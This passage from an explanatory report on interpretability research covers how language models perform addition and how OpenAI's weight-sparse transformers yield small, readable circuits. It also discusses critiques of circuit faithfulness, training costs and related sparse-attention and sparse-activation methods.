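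Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the stricter test. They selected 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, which were enough to get 80% of the tested sums right. They then replaced the real inputs to these neurons with values from a formula made of lines and waves. The model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. By comparison, when Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in their modular addition network with formulas, its accuracy didn't change.

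We can't predict from these findings which sums a model will get wrong. The problems a model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected errors to come from problems covered by too few rules. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on the problems it got wrong, but this difference is too small to explain much. Most of both teams' experiments used only problems that the model got right, which makes failures harder to study. GPT-J got only 23% of additions right in Nikankin and colleagues' setting, which used larger numbers and no added instructions.

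Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic write that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. That figure covers every kind of prompt they tried, so it isn't a success rate for addition.

The replacement network is one source of error. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest replacement network for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or could predict very easily. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features do not reproduce. This correction makes the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that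 the explanation is complete.

The graphs also keep the model's attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moves between tokens but not why. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, adds a way to trace attention and describes many questions about it as still open. Finally, the researchers simplify the graphs before reading them. With their usual settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and cuts by 20% the share of the behaviour that the graph explains. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, far more than the two short paths for 36 + 59.

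The interventions matter because the graph leaves out much of what surrounds the exact path. Swapping one part of the addition table changes the last digit of a predicted year, which is good evidence that the path is real.

### Research since then

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open". In its experiments with larger additions, interchange interventions on one of the numbers in the early to middle layers lowered the probability of the original answer.

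Other papers examine how general these mechanisms are. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons behind the heuristics when a problem is written in symbols, words or code. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) examines whether language and arithmetic use separate circuits, partly by testing how well a circuit found for one task performs on another. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies the geometry of arithmetic, and *Beyond the Readout* (2026) proposes that models use a shared representation of numbers across different operations and kinds of input. Finding the same representation in all these settings would be evidence that the helix is not peculiar to one prompt format.

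The choice of model limits what researchers can compare. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran its addition experiments only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. A model that reads one digit at a time has to combine the digits, and might use something closer to the school method. The three main accounts also cover only models released by 2024, and only answers given without written working, so they don't show how a newer model adds when it writes out the steps or uses a calculator.

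### Is a collection of rules legible?

If every neuron followed an unrelated rule, a list of those thousands of rules could be as hard to understand as the network itself. The rules for addition are easier to summarise because most belong to a few families, such as ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and they combine mainly by adding support for possible answers.

The formulas for GPT-J show roughly how much shorter the description is. Each important neuron takes a weighted sum of 4,096 internal values. On two-digit additions, the formula for its input needs only 27 numbers, about 150 times fewer than the weights it replaces. The formulas for all 4,587 neurons still need about 124,000 numbers, many more than the 10,000 answers in a complete table of these sums. The table doesn't show the steps of the calculation, and nobody could keep 124,000 numbers in mind, so we understand the mechanism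 mainly through the families and the waves behind them.

Addition in these models is partly legible by this report's definition. A short description predicts which kinds of neurons matter for a sum, what happens when researchers swap certain features, and why many wrong answers are off by exactly 10. It can't yet predict the model's answer to each sum, including the mistakes, which would be closer to the standard ARC uses. A good next step would be to run the rules in place of the neurons. That would also test, for this one skill, Cheng's claim that a set of readable rules must be weaker than the language model it describes.

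In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer only to add numbers with many digits. They report that they verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases, with no known failures. So a network can learn to add using a mechanism that we can fully describe. General language models are trained on a much broader task, which doesn't require them to add perfectly or to keep addition separate from everything else they do.

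Waves appear in language models as they do in small networks, but their periods match the decimal system, whereas the frequencies in the modular addition networks varied from run to run. (Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because we count in tens, and the period of 2 stood out in their first analysis of GPT-J only when they used 360 numbers instead of 361.) This part of the mechanism is simple because language models learn from text in which people regularly write numbers in base ten.

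## Language models trained with sparse weights

The studies of addition in language models examined models trained in the ordinary way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead held most of a model's weights at zero during training, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. This is a much stricter version of the penalty on connections that made Clune and colleagues' evolved networks more modular.

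### The training rule

The models are transformers, typically with eight layers, that learn to predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps a set number of weights in each matrix, choosing those largest in magnitude, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7 becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight that was set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough to displace another. The procedure keeps every weight at first and gradually fewer as training continues, until only about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models.

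Unlike weight decay, a limit on the number of nonzero weights penalizes duplicate neurons. It therefore discourages spreading one concept over many neurons, as happens in superposition.

### Measuring a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

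For each task, the researchers pruned the model to find the smallest part that could still do it. They treated each neuron, and each number that a layer reads or writes, as a separate node. They switched nodes off by fixing them at their average value over the training text, and searched for a small set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. An edge is a nonzero weight between two remaining nodes, and the team's main measure of legibility is the average number of edges per circuit.

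At the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Part of this gap comes from measuring circuit size by the number of edges. If ten neurons in a dense model all read the same ten channels, that counts as 100 edges, even if most of them matter little.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. So sparse training seems to make circuits smaller, but the factor of 16 may overstate how much easier they are to follow.

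### How a model closes a string

Python accepts strings in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Two neurons near the start of the model respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

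An attention head in a later layer then copies this information to the last token. The head compares a number from the last token, the query, with a number from each earlier token, the key. The better they match, the more of the earlier token's value the head copies. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value, while the query is almost constant.

Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. Each token's share of the attention is proportional to e^(query × key), so the opening mark gets e^6/(e^6 + 9), or about 98%. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for the other tokens, the head outputs about 0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

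Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits are sufficient by fixing every node outside the circuit at its average, and the models still did the tasks. To test whether the circuits are necessary, they fixed only the circuit's few nodes at their averages and left everything else running normally. Performance became much worse.

They also checked the claim that the query is almost constant by replacing it with an exact constant throughout the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147. A constant therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the query's effect on the loss.

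The circuit explains how the model closes strings better than it explains what each part does. The two neurons and the attention head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and closing strings uses only 9 of them. One of the circuit's channels has the same meaning in all kinds of code: it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. But the researchers picked it as a clean example, and some other nodes have more than one meaning.

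### A mistake that the circuit predicts

The circuit for closing lists is better evidence of understanding, because it led the researchers to mistakes by the model that they had not seen before. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Another compares this average with a threshold, which determines whether the model writes one closing bracket or two.

The same number of open brackets gives a smaller average in a longer text. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets in 10 tokens would give 0.2, and the model would correctly close a nested list. Two open brackets in 40 tokens would give only 0.05, and the model would treat the list as flat.

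The unpruned model makes this mistake on long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list.

The published diagram of this circuit is simpler than the model. It shows 7 nodes and 4 edges, but Gao and colleagues had removed a later attention layer that does nearly the same job and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the diagram have another 1,217. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable contains a set or a string.

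### Is a small circuit an understood one?

Drori's main criticism is that pruning can produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use. One test used a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a man had to continue with "is" and one about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes. Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model in training, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

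Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and failed on same-gender sentences.

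Pruning selects a circuit only by its outputs and its size. It can therefore put together whatever happens to fit, as Wolfram says training does. When this happens, the circuit is small and readable, but its mechanism is not the one the model uses.

Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects it made them less faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task took about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to switch back on. A circuit that works only when all the other nodes are off would fail this test.

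The criticism weakens the average over 20 tasks, which depends on automatic pruning, more than it weakens the circuits that the team checked by hand. A circuit that was only an artifact of pruning would be unlikely to predict the full model's mistakes with long lists. But Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that any two values supposed to have the same meaning be interchangeable.

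Counting edges can also miss a simple mechanism. The waves in modular addition involve many weights, but a short formula describes them. Gao and colleagues tested simplicity another way, by checking whether they could replace each node's range of values with just two, on and off. This was generally easier in models with more nonzero weights, even though their circuits were larger.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without first choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for recognising such places. One weight, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". A rule passed if two conditions held reliably on new text: restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered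 most of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered little.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model still have no rule that reliably predicts when they matter. The true share of understandable weights may be higher than the remaining 15%, because the rules couldn't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". But even a reliable rule doesn't explain what a weight computes.

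### The price

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Training for longer improves its predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

In the experiments, making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. A wider model has more possible places for those weights, and each neuron has fewer connections on average. But the team found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. Even the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million weights.

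Sparse models are inefficient partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense matrices, but only about 60 trillion on other work. If it treats a sparse matrix as dense, and one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, then 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted on zeros. Chips designed for sparse models could reduce the waste, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models would still never be as efficient as dense ones, because routing individual weights takes extra wiring.

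In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the project, calls the need to train a new model "a terrible cost" that the team accepts in return for clean circuits.

### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

Because sparse models are unlikely to replace dense ones, the team also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model with *bridges* that translate between the two models' internal values at every layer. The training rewarded accurate translation, as well as matching the dense model's predictions in mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

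The researchers then gave the models a double-quoted string and set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single-quoted string. When they translated this change and applied it to the dense model, it became much more likely to predict a closing single quote. A second test, with a channel that indicates whether a line begins with a word such as "while", worked less well.

These results suggest that the dense model represents and uses the same properties. They don't show that it computes those properties by the same steps, and they come from two channels that the researchers chose by hand.

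An approach that takes fewer resources starts from the dense weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense matrix by the product of two sparse ones. Each number passed from the first sparse matrix to the second has few inputs and outputs, and can serve as a unit of a circuit. They report that their method finds circuits with fewer edges than other methods do at the same accuracy, and uses less than 1% as much data. They tested it on models of up to 27 billion parameters, though in the largest they replaced only one matrix at a time.

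Dense models may also be easier to interpret than proponents of sparse training assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as those that sparse autoencoders find.

### Sparse attention and sparse activity

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue training a finished model and leave its weights dense. They add a switch to every attention link between two tokens, and train the model to

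minimise the expected number of open links, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is close to the original loss. While the loss is below τ, the pressure to close links increases, and when the loss rises above τ, the pressure eases.

OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across several tasks on this model and GPT-2, explaining 90% of the preference for the right answer took 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than before.

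Draye and colleagues also trained small models to add two-digit numbers, with and without the penalty. The ordinary model spread information about each digit over all the tokens. The model with sparse attention first gathered the two digits it had to add, then used the carry only when there was one.

This method reduces a model's ability far less than sparse weights do and works on much larger models, but it gives a coarser explanation. A person can see which tokens and attention heads matter for an answer, but the neurons that process the information are as densely connected as before.

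In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Each layer of their model has 8,192 neurons, only eight of which can be active at a time. They had a language model describe 100 of the neurons, then use each description to predict which pieces of text would activate that neuron. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

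The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach that loss. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from 35 models of different sizes that lowering the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 without raising the loss takes about 2.3 times the width. So here too, a larger model can be made easier to understand without raising the loss, at least among small models that write children's stories.

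### Wolfram's trade-off

Wolfram expects that restricting training to understandable results would lose much of what makes machine learning successful. These experiments contradict the strongest form of that claim. Sparse models can predict code as well as small dense models, and they do simple tasks with much smaller circuits. OLMo-7B kept nearly all of its ability with less than 1% of its attention links. Within the range tested, a developer can get simpler mechanisms by using more computation or a larger model, rather than by giving up ability.

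A weaker form of the claim still holds, because the developer's budget is limited. If a training method costs 100 times as much for the same model and data, a developer on a fixed budget has to train a smaller model or use less data, and the result will be less capable. Clune and colleagues' evolved networks lost no accuracy when connections were penalized, but predicting code depends on many separate facts about libraries and names. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this kind of complexity to the world.

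The experiments also provide little evidence about the parts of the models that nobody has explained. A programmer could write the rule for closing a string in one line, and such rules probably account for a small part of a language model's usefulness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Wolfram could reply that the models' success depends on these unexplained parts. Researchers could test this by keeping only the weights whose role they can explain and measuring how well the model still predicts code.
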